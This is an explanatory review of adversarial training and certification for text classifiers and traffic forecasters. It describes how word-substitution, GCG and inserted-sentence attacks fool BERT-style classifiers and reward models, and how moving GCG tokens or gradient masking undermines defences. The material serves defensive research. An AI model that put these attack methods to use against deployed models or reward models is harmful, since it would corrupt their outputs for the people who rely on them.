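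$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \tau\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\nabla_\theta L(\theta, X+\delta_t, y)$$

*X* holds the original embeddings and τ is the learning rate. With *K* = 3, the model learns from three versions of each text, as if the batch were three times as large. These extra gradients are "free", but training still takes roughly *K* times as much computation as usual.

### Why clean accuracy can rise

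FreeLB raised BERT's average score on GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4, although BERT did slightly worse on one task, recognising paraphrases. It also raised the score of the large version of RoBERTa from 88.5 to 88.8. Zhu and colleagues contrast these gains with adversarially trained image models, which lose up to 10% of their accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 15% on ImageNet.

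Adversarial training may help by improving the embeddings. In Miyato and colleagues' ordinary model, "bad" was the third-closest word to "good", because both words fit the same places in a sentence. After adversarial training, it was only the 19th-closest. Training a model to give the same answer when an embedding shifts slightly may push words with opposite meanings apart.

Zhu and colleagues instead cite theory that links stable outputs to better performance on new data. They measured how much the loss could rise near each text, and the typical rise was smaller after FreeLB on all three tasks they checked. But stability does not explain why image models lose accuracy, since adversarial training makes their outputs more stable too. Perturbation size may partly explain the difference, because text classifiers also lose accuracy when training covers larger perturbations.

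### Training on attacked sentences

A trainer can also run a word-substitution attack on the training texts and add the results to the data. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, designed a faster attack for this purpose, A2T. It ranks words by the size of the gradient at their embeddings instead of deleting them one at a time, and it checks sentence similarity with a smaller model.

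A2T attacked 1,000 IMDB reviews in 5,988 seconds, compared with 17,268 for TextFooler. At that speed, TextFooler would need four days to attack all 20,000 training reviews once. Yoo and Qi generate new adversarial examples before each pass through the data instead of before each update, and aim for only 20% as many examples as the training set contains. For IMDB, that is 4,000 reviews, which A2T could attack in less than seven hours, plus time to replace failed attempts. In a test on IMDB, generating more examples than this did not make the model more robust.

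The table gives the success rates of five attacks on BERT before and after training with A2T. PSO takes its replacement words from HowNet, another hand-built dictionary.

| Attack | IMDB | Short film reviews | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 42.9% → 12.7% | 20.9% → 13.2% | 25.4% → 11.5% | 53.3% → 15.6% |
| TextFooler | 85.0% → 66.0% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 55.9% → 57.9% | 97.5% → 92.2% |
| BAE | 60.5% → 46.7% | 52.6% → 51.5% | 37.8% → 34.4% | 76.7% → 75.9% |
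| PWWS | 87.5% → 70.9% | 82.1% → 80.4% | 67.9% → 65.4% | 98.5% → 97.5% |
| PSO | 43.8% → 16.5% | 81.6% → 73.2% | 40.3% → 26.4% | 92.1% → 89.1% |

Yoo and Qi emphasise that the training helped against attacks it did not use. That is clearly true on IMDB, but most of the gains on short reviews and SNLI are only a few points, and TextFooler became slightly more successful on Yelp. A2T follows strict limits like those of Morris and colleagues, so the model trains on close synonyms, while TextFooler also uses looser ones, some of which change the correct label.

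Testing on saved adversarial examples greatly overstates a model's robustness. The adversarially trained model correctly classified 94% of the IMDB texts with which TextFooler had fooled ordinary BERT. When TextFooler searched for new adversarial examples against the trained model, it succeeded 66% of the time.

Training with A2T slightly raised BERT's clean accuracy on all three review datasets, for example from 93.97% to 94.49% on IMDB, and lowered it from 90.29% to 90.16% on SNLI. A version that took its replacement words from a language model lowered accuracy on all four datasets, to 87.87% on SNLI. Yoo and Qi suspect that these replacements often change the meaning, so the model trains on wrong labels. The low agreement on BAE's labels in Dyrmishi and colleagues' reader study supports this.

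Trainers can also generate the attacked sentences with gradients, and *TextGrad* (2022) uses a PGD-style attack in this way.

### The region between synonyms

Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, perturb embeddings but let them move only between a word's synonyms. The permitted region is the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the synonyms. Every point in it is a weighted average of their embeddings:

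$$\hat{v} = \sum_j w_j v_j, \qquad w_j \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j w_j = 1$$

In the invented embeddings used earlier, "good" is at (0.8, 0.1), "decent" at (0.5, 0.3) and "fine" at (0.7, −0.2). The hull is the triangle with these corners. Weights of 50%, 30% and 20% give the point (0.69, 0.10), inside the triangle. A circle around "good" wide enough to include the other two words has more than seven times the triangle's area. Much of the extra area lies in directions with no synonym, so a model that has to resist every change within the circle may lose useful distinctions.

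The attack in the inner step adjusts the weights by gradient to raise the loss. Because a mixture of words is not a text, it also has a penalty on the entropy of the weights:

$$H(w) = -\sum_j w_j \log w_j$$

Three equal weights have an entropy of 1.10, while weights of 98%, 1% and 1% have an entropy of 0.11, so the penalty favours points close to one real word. It raised a convolutional network's accuracy under the PWWS attack from 61.6% to 75.7%.

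Dong and colleagues compared several kinds of training on a recurrent network for IMDB reviews.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Genetic attack | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.5% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Embeddings perturbed in any direction | 84.6% | 20.1% | 11.7% |
| Word swaps chosen with HotFlip's estimate | 83.2% | 72.5% | 66.7% |
| Smallest box around the synonyms | 76.8% | 64.7% | 59.6% |
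| Convex hull of the synonyms | 82.5% | 79.0% | 77.1% |

The hull gave the best accuracy under attack but lowered clean accuracy by six points. BERT's clean accuracy fell much further, from 92.2% to 77.5%, while its accuracy under the genetic attack rose from 16.4% to 70.2%. Even the unrestricted perturbation, which had helped Miyato and colleagues' classifiers, lowered clean accuracy here. Dong and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best accuracy under attack, so their results show how much clean accuracy is lost when robustness is the only aim.

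The robustness figures also depend on the attacks using the same list of synonyms that the defence was trained on. This favours the defence, because a real attacker can use any dictionary.

### A benchmark with the same limits for every attack

Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, removed that advantage. They drew the attackers' synonyms from counter-fitted embeddings and the defenders' from ordinary ones, although the two lists still overlapped. They also set four limits on every attack:

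- The altered text had to have a similarity of at least 0.84 to the original, as measured by the Universal Sentence Encoder.
- The attacker could consider at most 50 replacements for a word.
- The attacker could change at most 30% of the words in AG's News and 10% in IMDB, where the texts are longer.
- The attacker could send at most 50 queries per word of text, or about 2,200 for an average news item and 10,400 for an average review.

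All the classifiers were versions of BERT. The last three columns for each dataset give accuracy under TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack on 1,000 random texts.

| Defence | Method | AG's News: clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack | IMDB: clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.5 | 19.1 | 23.5 | 27.2 | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
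| Augmentation | Attacked sentences | 94.4 | 38.6 | 43.3 | 42.9 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 16.1 | 7.4 |
| MixADA | Attacked sentences and blends | 94.3 | 37.5 | 36.4 | 39.1 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 11.5 | 7.6 |
| PGD | Embeddings | 94.7 | 24.8 | 26.7 | 39.4 | 93.2 | 26.0 | 18.9 | 21.0 |
| FreeLB | Embeddings | 94.7 | 31.6 | 32.9 | 43.9 | 93.0 | 29.4 | 22.9 | 21.7 |
| TA-VAT | Embeddings | 94.8 | 31.0 | 34.2 | 45.0 | 93.0 | 28.2 | 22.8 | 19.2 |
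| InfoBERT | Embeddings | 95.1 | 31.8 | 36.3 | 42.4 | 92.0 | 19.2 | 12.7 | 11.3 |
| DNE | Synonym hull | 93.9 | 28.7 | 28.2 | 42.4 | 90.4 | 28.0 | 26.5 | 27.0 |
| ASCC (Dong and colleagues) | Synonym hull | 92.3 | 28.2 | 37.0 | 32.7 | 87.8 | 19.4 | 14.1 | 11.0 |
| SAFER | Randomly altered copies | 94.3 | 31.8 | 41.2 | 39.3 | 91.5 | 39.5 | 40.0 | 38.5 |
| RanMASK | Randomly altered copies | 91.7 | 37.9 | 45.0 | 49.5 | 92.3 | 22.0 | 18.0 | 36.0 |
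| FreeLB++ | Embeddings | 95.1 | 51.5 | 55.9 | 41.8 | 93.2 | 45.3 | 42.9 | 39.9 |

FreeLB++, the benchmark's own method, has the highest average accuracy under attack on both datasets, at 49.7% on AG's News and 42.7% on IMDB. RanMASK comes second on AG's News and SAFER second on IMDB, and both are based on randomised smoothing. Augmentation comes third on AG's News but near the bottom on IMDB, and it requires knowing the attack in advance.

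Dong and colleagues' method does far worse here than in their own tests, partly because of its synonym list. When Li and colleagues gave it the attackers' list, its accuracy on news under TextFooler rose from 28.2% to 39.0%.

Li and colleagues tested the two smoothing methods by averaging the scores of the altered copies of each text. Both methods look much better if the copies vote instead. SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler, for example, rises from 31.8% with averaging to 78.6% with voting. The votes are often nearly unanimous, so a small change to the text rarely changes the result, and the attacker can't tell which word substitutions help. This resembles gradient masking, and Li and colleagues recommend averaging for fair comparisons.

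FreeLB++ removes FreeLB's limit on the size of the perturbation and takes more steps. Each step moves the embeddings by at most α, so the perturbation is still limited to *t*α after *t* steps. Li and colleagues used 30 steps for news and 10 for reviews. Clean accuracy peaked at five steps, while accuracy under attack peaked at 30. Training with 30 steps takes about 30 times as much computation as ordinary training.

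The large lead of FreeLB++ comes partly from tuning. Li and colleagues ran the older defences with their published settings but tuned their own. In a separate test, raising the perturbation limit for PGD training from 0.01 to 1 increased accuracy on news under TextFooler from 21.8% to 45.2%. PGD with the larger limit also scored 45.3% under BERT-Attack, better than FreeLB++. A larger perturbation therefore seems to matter more than FreeLB's way of averaging gradients.

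### Why a perturbation that matches no word can help

Swapping one word for another also changes the embedding the classifier receives. If training makes the classifier's answer stable throughout a region around the embedding of "good", and the embedding of "decent" lies in that region, swapping "good" for "decent" won't change the answer, even if training never used that exact embedding.

The region has to be large enough, though. In the invented example, "decent" is 0.36 away from "good", so a perturbation limited to 0.1 cannot reach it, and five such swaps in one text would have a total distance of about 0.81. An attacker who changes embeddings is strictly stronger than one who changes text, as Zhu and colleagues describe, only if the limit is large enough to include the swaps. Otherwise the text attacker can swap in words that the training never covered. This fits the benchmark, where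 larger perturbations gave much better protection.

Small perturbations still helped a little, perhaps because they make the classifier's scores change more gradually. Each swap then tends to change the scores less, and a greedy attack has less information to guide it. This protects less than removing the harmful swaps would, because a better search might still find them.

If the perturbation is too large, it covers words with other meanings. Li and colleagues suggest that this is why both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack eventually fall as the number of steps grows.

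Perturbing embeddings did less well in a newer benchmark, Wang and Lin's *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025), which tested defences on six datasets. On one set of short film reviews, PGD training raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler only from 6.59% to 8.73%. Wang and Lin argue that such perturbations represent real altered text poorly. But their PGD training used five steps of 0.03, so it could move embeddings at most 0.15 from the starting point. They also did not test FreeLB++, and they ran their attacks with default settings instead of Li and colleagues' limits.

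The best methods in Wang and Lin's tests soften the classifier's confidence during training. Wang and Lin warn of an "illusion of robustness" in models with extreme confidence, whose scores barely change and so cannot guide an attacker. The same concern applies to defences that adjust confidence. TextFooler and TextBugger, the two attacks in these tests, both rely on confidence scores, so an attack that uses only predicted labels would be a useful further test.

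### Large models and unfamiliar attacks

Adversarial training also works on much larger classifiers. Howe and colleagues trained models with up to 11.6 billion parameters against GCG. In each round, they attacked 200 new texts and trained the model on 1,000 examples, some attacked and some clean. On several tasks, GCG's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on unaltered texts usually stayed the same or improved.

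Larger models needed fewer rounds to become equally robust, but each round took so much more computation that the total was higher. The total was still small compared with the computation used for pretraining. Adversarial training with 0.001% of the pretraining computation cut the success rate of a GCG attack on spam classifiers from 50% to less than 10%.

On spam classification, each time the defender doubled the computation used for training, an attacker needed less than double the computation to keep a 2% success rate. Larger models took more computation to attack, so Howe and colleagues think defenders could eventually gain the advantage, but only if this trend continues beyond the sizes they tested.

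GCG normally adds its tokens at the end of a text, and moving them defeated much of this training. When the attack put them 90% of the way through the text, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones kept less. No model reliably resisted the attack when it put the tokens at the start.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* tests more kinds of attack. One experiment uses reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training. The table gives the attacks' success rates against a model with 3 billion parameters. The three kinds of edits and swaps succeed if they make a bad answer outscore a good one. Inserting an unrelated sentence succeeds if it raises a good answer's score.

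| Training against | Simple edits | HotFlip swaps | Language-model swaps | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Perturbed embeddings (PGD) | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 1.99% |
| Simple edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| HotFlip swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| All four | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

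PGD training helped only slightly, though it used a single step. It also leaves the number of word pieces unchanged, whereas an inserted sentence adds pieces and a misspelling can split a word into several. The combined training did best overall, and the model's average score on ordinary tests fell only from 63.3 to 62.9. It raised that score for two kinds of search model.

The success rates are high partly because the search was very large, with 256 candidates at each step. Swaps from a language model still succeeded 97% of the time after the combined training, but took an average of 83 steps instead of 49.

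Spam filters have a similar problem with unfamiliar attacks. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) trained BERT on text messages with only two kinds of change, inserted characters and invisible ones. Against related attacks it had not seen, the model came within 2.3 percentage points of one trained on the full range. It remained vulnerable to attacks that change how characters are encoded. The operator could add those attacks to the training data, but each addition requires more data and longer fine-tuning, as *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026) also points out.

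## Adversarial training of traffic forecasters

Adversarial training is easier for traffic forecasts than for text, because PGD produces usable false readings without a search over words. With five PGD steps per batch, the trainer runs the forecaster about six times for each update instead of once. Training data are historical, so the trainer, unlike a live attacker, has the true speeds that followed each set of readings and doesn't need stand-in labels.

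Two parts of the image method have to change. An image classifier's loss depends on the probability it gives to the right class, but a forecaster produces speeds, so the trainer uses the squared gap between forecast and true speed. The trainer also has to decide which sensors to attack. In simplified form, Liu, Zhang and Liu write the aim as

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{S,\,\delta}\;\sum_t \left\|f_\theta(X_t + S_t\delta_t) - Y_t\right\|_2^2$$

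Here $X_t$ contains the recent readings, $Y_t$ the speeds that followed, and $\delta_t$ the changes to the readings, each limited to ε. The mask $S_t$ selects up to a fixed number of victim sensors.

Squaring the errors gives large ones much more influence on training. A forecast off by 40 miles per hour counts 16 times as much as one off by 10, so the most damaging attacks largely determine what the model learns.

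### The first test

In 2022, Liu, Liu and Jiang tested three kinds of training on PEMS-BAY. The first, plain adversarial training, ran PGD on randomly chosen sensors. The second ran their own attack on salient sensors. The third was Mixup, which normally blends pairs of training examples and their labels, but they describe their version as training on a random selection of clean and altered readings. The table gives the MAE in miles per hour under four attacks, which choose sensors at random or by PageRank, centrality or number of links.

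| Training | No attack | Random sensors | Worst of the four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.03 | 6.15 | 6.17 |
| Plain adversarial | 2.12 | 2.54 | 2.57 |
| Adversarial, salient sensors | 2.09 | 2.47 | 2.47 |
| Mixup | 2.31 | 2.75 | 2.78 |

The attack on random sensors raised the undefended model's error by 4.1 miles per hour, but raised the error of the model with plain adversarial training by only 0.4. Even under attack, all three defended models were more accurate than the historical average, which had an error of 2.88.

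Choosing salient sensors for training lowered the error under attack by another 0.07, though this may be due to chance. Liu, Liu and Jiang give a standard deviation of 0.02 for plain training under this attack but none for the clean error, so they probably repeated the attack on one trained model. When Liu, Zhang and Liu later ran the whole experiment five times, the standard deviation for plain training was 0.15.

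The test also left out the strongest attack in the 2022 paper, the one on salient sensors. The later study included it.

### Why attacking fewer sensors works better

Liu, Zhang and Liu found that attacking a smaller share of sensors during training gave lower errors under the same test attack, although they had expected that attacking more would protect more of the network. The attacked sensors were chosen at random. The training loss was unstable with 80% of sensors under attack and fell more smoothly with 10%.

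They attribute the problem to overfitting, but an unstable training loss is weak evidence of that, because an overfitted model usually does well on its training data and badly on new data. A more likely explanation is that too few genuine readings remain for the model to learn from. A PEMS-BAY sensor has about seven neighbours on average. If an attacker falsifies 10% of sensors at random, at least four of the seven are unaltered more than 99% of the time. If the attacker falsifies 80%, that happens about 3% of the time.

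If the defence works because of unattacked neighbours, it should help less when a forecaster takes only one series as input. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, Anand and Pappas (2026) trained such a model on clean data, then fine-tuned it on altered inputs paired with the true future values. They limited the attack to stay just below the point where it would set off a detector, rather than to a fixed ε. This training lowered the error under attack by up to 10%, compared with about 59% for plain training in the 2022 traffic test. The difference fits the explanation, although the two studies also used different attacks and models.

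The sensors attacked during training also have to vary. Liu, Zhang and Liu found that always attacking the sensors with the most links or the highest PageRank protected the model less than attacking new random sensors at each step. If the same 10% of sensors are attacked every time, the model is never trained on false readings from the other 90%.

### A network that chooses the sensors

Choosing sensors at random takes little computation but may miss the most damaging combinations. PEMS-BAY has about 10⁴⁵ possible sets of 33 sensors, far too many to test. Liu, Zhang and Liu therefore trained a second network, a policy network, to choose the sensors. Their full method is called reinforced dynamic adversarial training (RDAT).

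The policy network first turns each sensor's recent readings into a list of numbers, using layers similar to Graph WaveNet's. It then picks sensors one at a time, without repeats. Each pick depends on the previous pick and on a summary of the whole sensor network.

To judge a set of sensors, the trainer adds random noise of up to ±ε to their readings and measures the forecaster's squared error. The policy network's reward is

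$$r = L(\Omega_{\text{policy}}) - L(\Omega_{\text{baseline}})$$

where *L* is that error, $\Omega_{\text{policy}}$ is the set chosen by the policy network and $\Omega_{\text{baseline}}$ is a set chosen by the 2022 saliency method.

The reward is measured against a baseline because the forecaster improves during training. Suppose the policy network's choice of sensors first causes an error of 50 and the baseline's causes 40, and later the errors are 12 and 10. If the reward were the error itself, it would fall from 50 to 12, as if the policy network had become much worse. The difference between the two errors falls from 10 to 2 but stays positive, so the policy network is still rewarded for choosing better than the baseline. Training then makes the policy network more likely to choose sets of sensors that earned high rewards.

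Random noise saves computation, but it poorly approximates PGD's coordinated changes. The policy network therefore learns which sensors are sensitive to noise, and these may not be the sensors where PGD does the most damage.

The first stage of training alternates between updating the policy network and updating a forecaster. The second stage trains a new forecaster while keeping the policy network fixed. In this stage, the policy network chooses which sensors to attack, and PGD calculates their false readings. This is faster than continuing to train both networks, but the policy network cannot adapt to the new forecaster's weaknesses.

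### Learning from the previous epoch

Because the victim sensors keep changing, Liu, Zhang and Liu were concerned that the forecaster would forget how to handle earlier ones. They added a form of distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. The teacher is the same forecaster as it was one epoch earlier, an epoch being one pass through the training data. The loss becomes

$$\left\|f_\theta(X') - Y\right\|_2^2 + \alpha\left\|f_\theta(X') - f_{\text{prev}}(X)\right\|_2^2$$

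where $X'$ contains false readings, $X$ contains the real ones, $f_{\text{prev}}$ is the teacher and α is 0.4.

Suppose the true speed is 60 miles per hour and the teacher forecast 62. The loss is then lowest when the new forecast is

$$\frac{60 + 0.4 \times 62}{1.4} \approx 60.6$$

The second term generally has the same effect as replacing each true speed with a blend of 71% the true speed and 29% the teacher's forecast, except that it also makes the loss 1.4 times as large. The blended labels are less noisy than the true speeds because forecasts leave out much of the random variation in real traffic.

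This may explain the benefit better than forgetting does. The teacher receives only real readings, so its forecasts carry little direct information about how it handled false ones. Distillation did make training more consistent. It apparently reduced the standard deviation between runs by 60% on PEMS-BAY and 27% on PeMS-D4. (The sentence that reports these figures has the comparison the wrong way round, but the rest of the paragraph makes the meaning clear.)

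### How much RDAT adds

Liu, Zhang and Liu trained Graph WaveNet with 10% of sensors under attack and tested it with 20%, using a budget of 0.5 for both. They compared RDAT with plain training, training on salient sensors, Mixup, GraphAT (designed for graph data) and TRADES (developed for images). Each cell gives the MAE without an attack, under PGD on random sensors, and under PGD on salient sensors, averaged over five runs.

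| Training | PEMS-BAY (mph) | PeMS-D4 (vehicles) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.78; 6.42; 7.82 | 22.4; 84.8; 106.2 |
| Plain adversarial | 1.89; 2.19; 2.20 | 23.7; 26.2; 28.1 |
| Adversarial, salient sensors | 1.94; 2.19; 2.23 | 24.7; 27.8; 27.5 |
| Mixup | 1.98; 2.22; 2.30 | 24.4; 27.3; 29.1 |
| GraphAT | 2.02; 2.35; 2.32 | 24.2; 26.6; 29.2 |
| TRADES | 1.82; 2.36; 2.94 | 22.2; 30.1; 37.2 |
| RDAT | 1.80; 2.02; 2.09 | 24.4; 25.7; 27.5 |

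Most of RDAT's protection comes from plain adversarial training, the defence carried over from images. Under the attack on random sensors, RDAT lowers the PEMS-BAY error by 4.40 miles per hour, and plain adversarial training lowers it by 4.23, or 96% as much. On PeMS-D4, the figure is 99%.

RDAT's extra gain on PEMS-BAY is probably real, because the difference of 0.17 is larger than either method's standard deviation. On PeMS-D4, the difference is 0.5 vehicles and the standard deviations are about 1.0 and 1.3, so the two methods are effectively tied. RDAT also has a higher clean error there, at 24.4 compared with 23.7 for plain training and 22.4 for ordinary training.

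Choosing salient sensors without the policy network gave no clear benefit. It matched plain training on PEMS-BAY under the attack on random sensors and did slightly worse on PeMS-D4. These results make it more likely that the small advantage in the 2022 test was due to chance.

RDAT also had the lowest errors when the attacker controlled 40%, 60%, 80% or all of the sensors. Liu, Zhang and Liu report that it improved on the other methods by 14% on PEMS-BAY and 3% on PeMS-D4 when all the sensors were under attack.

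### TRADES on forecasts

In 2022, Liu, Liu and Jiang wrote that TRADES "cannot be directly applied in regression tasks", meaning tasks where a model predicts a number. The image version trains on clean examples and adds a penalty when the network's class probabilities change under attack. A forecaster has no class probabilities, but a trainer can penalise the change in its forecasts instead:

$$\left\|f_\theta(X) - Y\right\|_2^2 + \beta\left\|f_\theta(X') - f_\theta(X)\right\|_2^2$$

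The weight β sets the balance between accuracy on real readings and stability under attack.

Liu, Zhang and Liu included TRADES a year later, but describe their version only as balancing accuracy and robustness. The results suggest the balance favoured accuracy. TRADES had the lowest clean error of any method on PeMS-D4 and the second lowest of the defended models on PEMS-BAY. Under attack it did worst of all the defences, although it was practically tied with GraphAT on PEMS-BAY with random sensors. A larger penalty might have brought its performance under attack closer to that of the other defences.

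The method may not have been TRADES. Both papers call it "TRADE" and cite a different work, by Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh, about defending against several kinds of perturbation at once. Zhang cites the paper that introduced TRADES. The results are therefore weak evidence about how well TRADES can work for forecasts.

### Other forecasters pay a higher price

The small loss in clean accuracy is partly specific to Graph WaveNet. Liu, Zhang and Liu also trained STGCN and ASTGCN on PeMS-D4. Each cell gives the MAE, in vehicles, without an attack and under a PGD attack on random sensors.

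| Forecaster | Ordinary training | Plain adversarial training | RDAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph WaveNet | 22.4; 84.8 | 23.7; 26.2 | 24.4; 25.7 |
| STGCN | 27.9; 88.6 | 33.3; 39.8 | 34.3; 41.5 |
| ASTGCN | 27.3; 111.9 | 34.7; 60.9 | 35.0; 57.2 |

Plain adversarial training raised error on clean data by 6% for Graph WaveNet, 20% for STGCN and 27% for ASTGCN. ASTGCN's error under attack remained more than twice its original error on clean data. RDAT did slightly better than plain adversarial training on ASTGCN and slightly worse on STGCN. Its STGCN results varied so much between runs that the difference there means little.

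Liu, Zhang and Liu suggest that Graph WaveNet does better because it learns its own links between sensors and can give less weight to vulnerable ones.

Adversarial training makes a forecaster less accurate on clean data, so an operator gets worse forecasts even on days when nobody attacks. For Graph WaveNet, plain adversarial training lowers the average error only if the model is under attack more than 2% of the time, or about half an hour a day. The threshold is 10% for STGCN and 13%, or about three hours a day, for ASTGCN. An operator might still accept a higher average error to avoid a few very bad forecasts.

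Average error can also hide differences in performance between common and rare cases. *Alleviating Performance Disparity in Adversarial Spatiotemporal Graph Learning Under Zero-Inflated Distribution* (2025) examines data that consist mostly of zeros, such as records of traffic accidents and crimes. Adversarial training widened the gap in performance between the common cases and the rare ones, which could lead a model to miss serious events. Part of the problem was that the trainer attacked the places with the largest gradients, which tended to leave out the rare cases because their gradients were smaller. The paper's method adjusts the gradients so that the trainer picks places with non-zero records more often.

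Sudden jams are rare in speed data. A forecaster that learns to discount sudden falls in speed might react too slowly to a real jam. The averages for RDAT cover all traffic conditions, so they can't show whether this happened.

### Faulty and missing readings

Operators face broken sensors far more often than attackers, so researchers have also tried adversarial training as protection against ordinary faults. In *SAFER-predictor*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) first train a forecaster on clean data to teach it normal traffic patterns, then fine-tune it against worst-case changes to its inputs. They also derive an upper limit on its error for certain levels of noise. They report that the method made several forecasters more stable while keeping them accurate.

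Lin, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Grained Temporal-Spatial Graph Learning for Stable Traffic Flow Forecasting*, found much less benefit. Their forecaster, TSFusion, combines graph convolution with attention between distant sensors. They tested it with and without adversarial training. Adversarial training helped slightly when they added random noise at five levels, but the two versions performed almost identically when they replaced 10%, 30% or 50% of the readings with zeros.

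This result makes sense because PGD makes coordinated changes within a limit, while random gaps in the readings remove information without pushing the forecast in any particular direction. Training that deliberately leaves out readings, like the dropout that Zhu and colleagues tested, is closer to the actual fault.

Even without adversarial training, TSFusion handled missing data much better than the other forecasters in the comparison. Lin and colleagues attribute this to its use of both local and distant patterns. For this kind of fault, the forecaster's design seems to have mattered more than adversarial training.

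### Attacks missing from the tests

The attacks on RDAT had full access to the defended model and used the true future speeds, which makes the tests stricter than an attack on a live system would be. They were mild in other ways, because PGD took only five steps of 0.1, the same settings as in training. In Zhang's tests on METR-LA, the damage from PGD grew with the number of steps until it levelled off at 20 to 40.

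The strongest RDAT results would therefore benefit from further checks. An attacker with a budget of 0.5 on 65 sensors raised the average error on PEMS-BAY by only 0.22 miles per hour. This could reflect real robustness, since 80% of the sensors still gave unaltered readings, but it could also be partly due to gradient masking. Neither Liu, Liu and Jiang nor Liu, Zhang and Liu tested their defences against gradient-free search or against false readings built on a substitute model, both of which can expose masking.

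Zhang points out that earlier defences of traffic forecasters were tested only against norm-bounded attacks meant to raise the average error across the whole network, an average that can hide damage on a single route. Those tests also left out false readings that imitate congestion, and Zhang found RDAT much less effective against these.

The RDAT experiments also left out MTGNN and DCRNN, which had been among the forecasters most vulnerable to earlier attacks.

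## Provable guarantees for text and forecasts

An adversarially trained model can withstand every attack in a test and still fail against an untested one. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) measured this gap on short film reviews, allowing up to three typos per review, each replacing a letter with one next to it on the keyboard. An adversarially trained network was 74.9% accurate when HotFlip chose the typos. When the researchers tried every permitted combination, as many as 1.4 million for a single review, accuracy was only 25.8%. For example, HotFlip missed that changing "seen" to "sern" in "you've seen them a million times" made a classifier label the review positive.

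The permitted changes can usually be combined in too many ways to test each one, so a certificate uses a calculation that covers all the combinations at once. Most certificates for text and forecasts use one of two techniques from image research, interval bounds or randomised smoothing.

### A box around the synonyms

Interval bounds follow the whole set of permitted inputs through the network. For an image, this set is already a box, because each pixel value can move up or down by ε. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, build a box for each word from its synonyms. For every number in the embedding, they find the lowest and highest values among the word and its permitted replacements:

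$$\ell_j = \min_{w \in S} \phi(w)_j, \qquad u_j = \max_{w \in S} \phi(w)_j$$

*S* contains the word and its replacements, and $\phi(w)_j$ is the *j*-th number in the embedding of *w*. With the invented embeddings used earlier, the box for "good", "decent" and "fine" runs from 0.5 to 0.8 in the first number and from −0.2 to 0.3 in the second.

Suppose a one-layer classifier computes the score 2*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 0.7 and labels a review positive if the score is above zero. Both weights are positive, so the lowest score in the box occurs when *x*₁ and *x*₂ are both at their lowest values.

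| Input | Score |
|---|---|
| good (0.8, 0.1) | 1.0 |
| decent (0.5, 0.3) | 0.6 |
| fine (0.7, −0.2) | 0.5 |
| Lowest point of the box (0.5, −0.2) | 0.1 |

The lowest score is still positive, which proves that no permitted replacement can change the label. If the classifier subtracted 1.0 instead of 0.7, all three words would still score above zero, but the lowest point of the box would score −0.2. The proof would fail because of a point that matches no word, so a missing certificate doesn't mean that an attack exists.

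In a deeper network, the same calculation gives a range for every value in the first layer, and these ranges form the box for the next layer. Functions such as ReLU never reverse the order of two numbers, so we only need to apply them to both ends of each range. The synonym hull that Dong and colleagues used for training fits the words more tightly, but a box is easier to pass through many layers.

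Jia and colleagues let the attacker replace every word, but Huang and colleagues limit the number of changes. A box around every word's possible replacements would therefore include far too many texts that exceed the limit. If the limit is three, Huang and colleagues take every text with a single change and move it three times as far from the original. Any text with up to three changes lies between these stretched points. They pass the points through the first layer, record the lowest and highest values, and use those ranges as boxes for the remaining layers.

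### How much accuracy the proofs cover

Interval bounds prove almost nothing about a classifier trained in the usual way. Jia and colleagues therefore train on a mix of the normal loss and the highest loss the bounds allow. They start with small boxes and gradually enlarge them, so the network learns to keep its ranges narrow. Each pass through the data takes two to four times as long as in normal training. The table shows their results on IMDB.

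| Classifier | Training | Accuracy under genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Convolutional | Random synonym swaps | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Convolutional | Interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| Recurrent | Interval bounds | 64.7% | 63.0% |

The genetic attack can miss damaging texts, and the bounds can fail to certify texts that are safe. True worst-case accuracy therefore lies between the last two columns, which are less than two points apart after interval training. Certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the genetic attack took more than three hours.

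The convolutional network's clean accuracy fell from 89% to 81%. On SNLI, a simpler model that ignores word order fell from 83% to 79%, with 72.7% certified. Huang and colleagues' models also lost some clean accuracy. Each cell in their table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy when they tried every permitted change.

| Task | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Interval training |
|---|---|---|---|
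| Film reviews, up to 3 typos | 79.8%; 10.3% | 79.0%; 25.8% | 74.2%; 73.1% |
| Film reviews, up to 3 synonyms | 84.8%; 69.8% | 85.0%; 74.6% | 81.7%; 76.5% |
| AG's News, up to 2 typos | 89.5%; 65.1% | 90.5%; 81.6% | 87.6%; 87.1% |

Interval training helped most against typos, which give the attacker far more options than synonyms do. Against synonyms, its worst-case accuracy was only two points higher than that of adversarial training, and it lost three points of clean accuracy.

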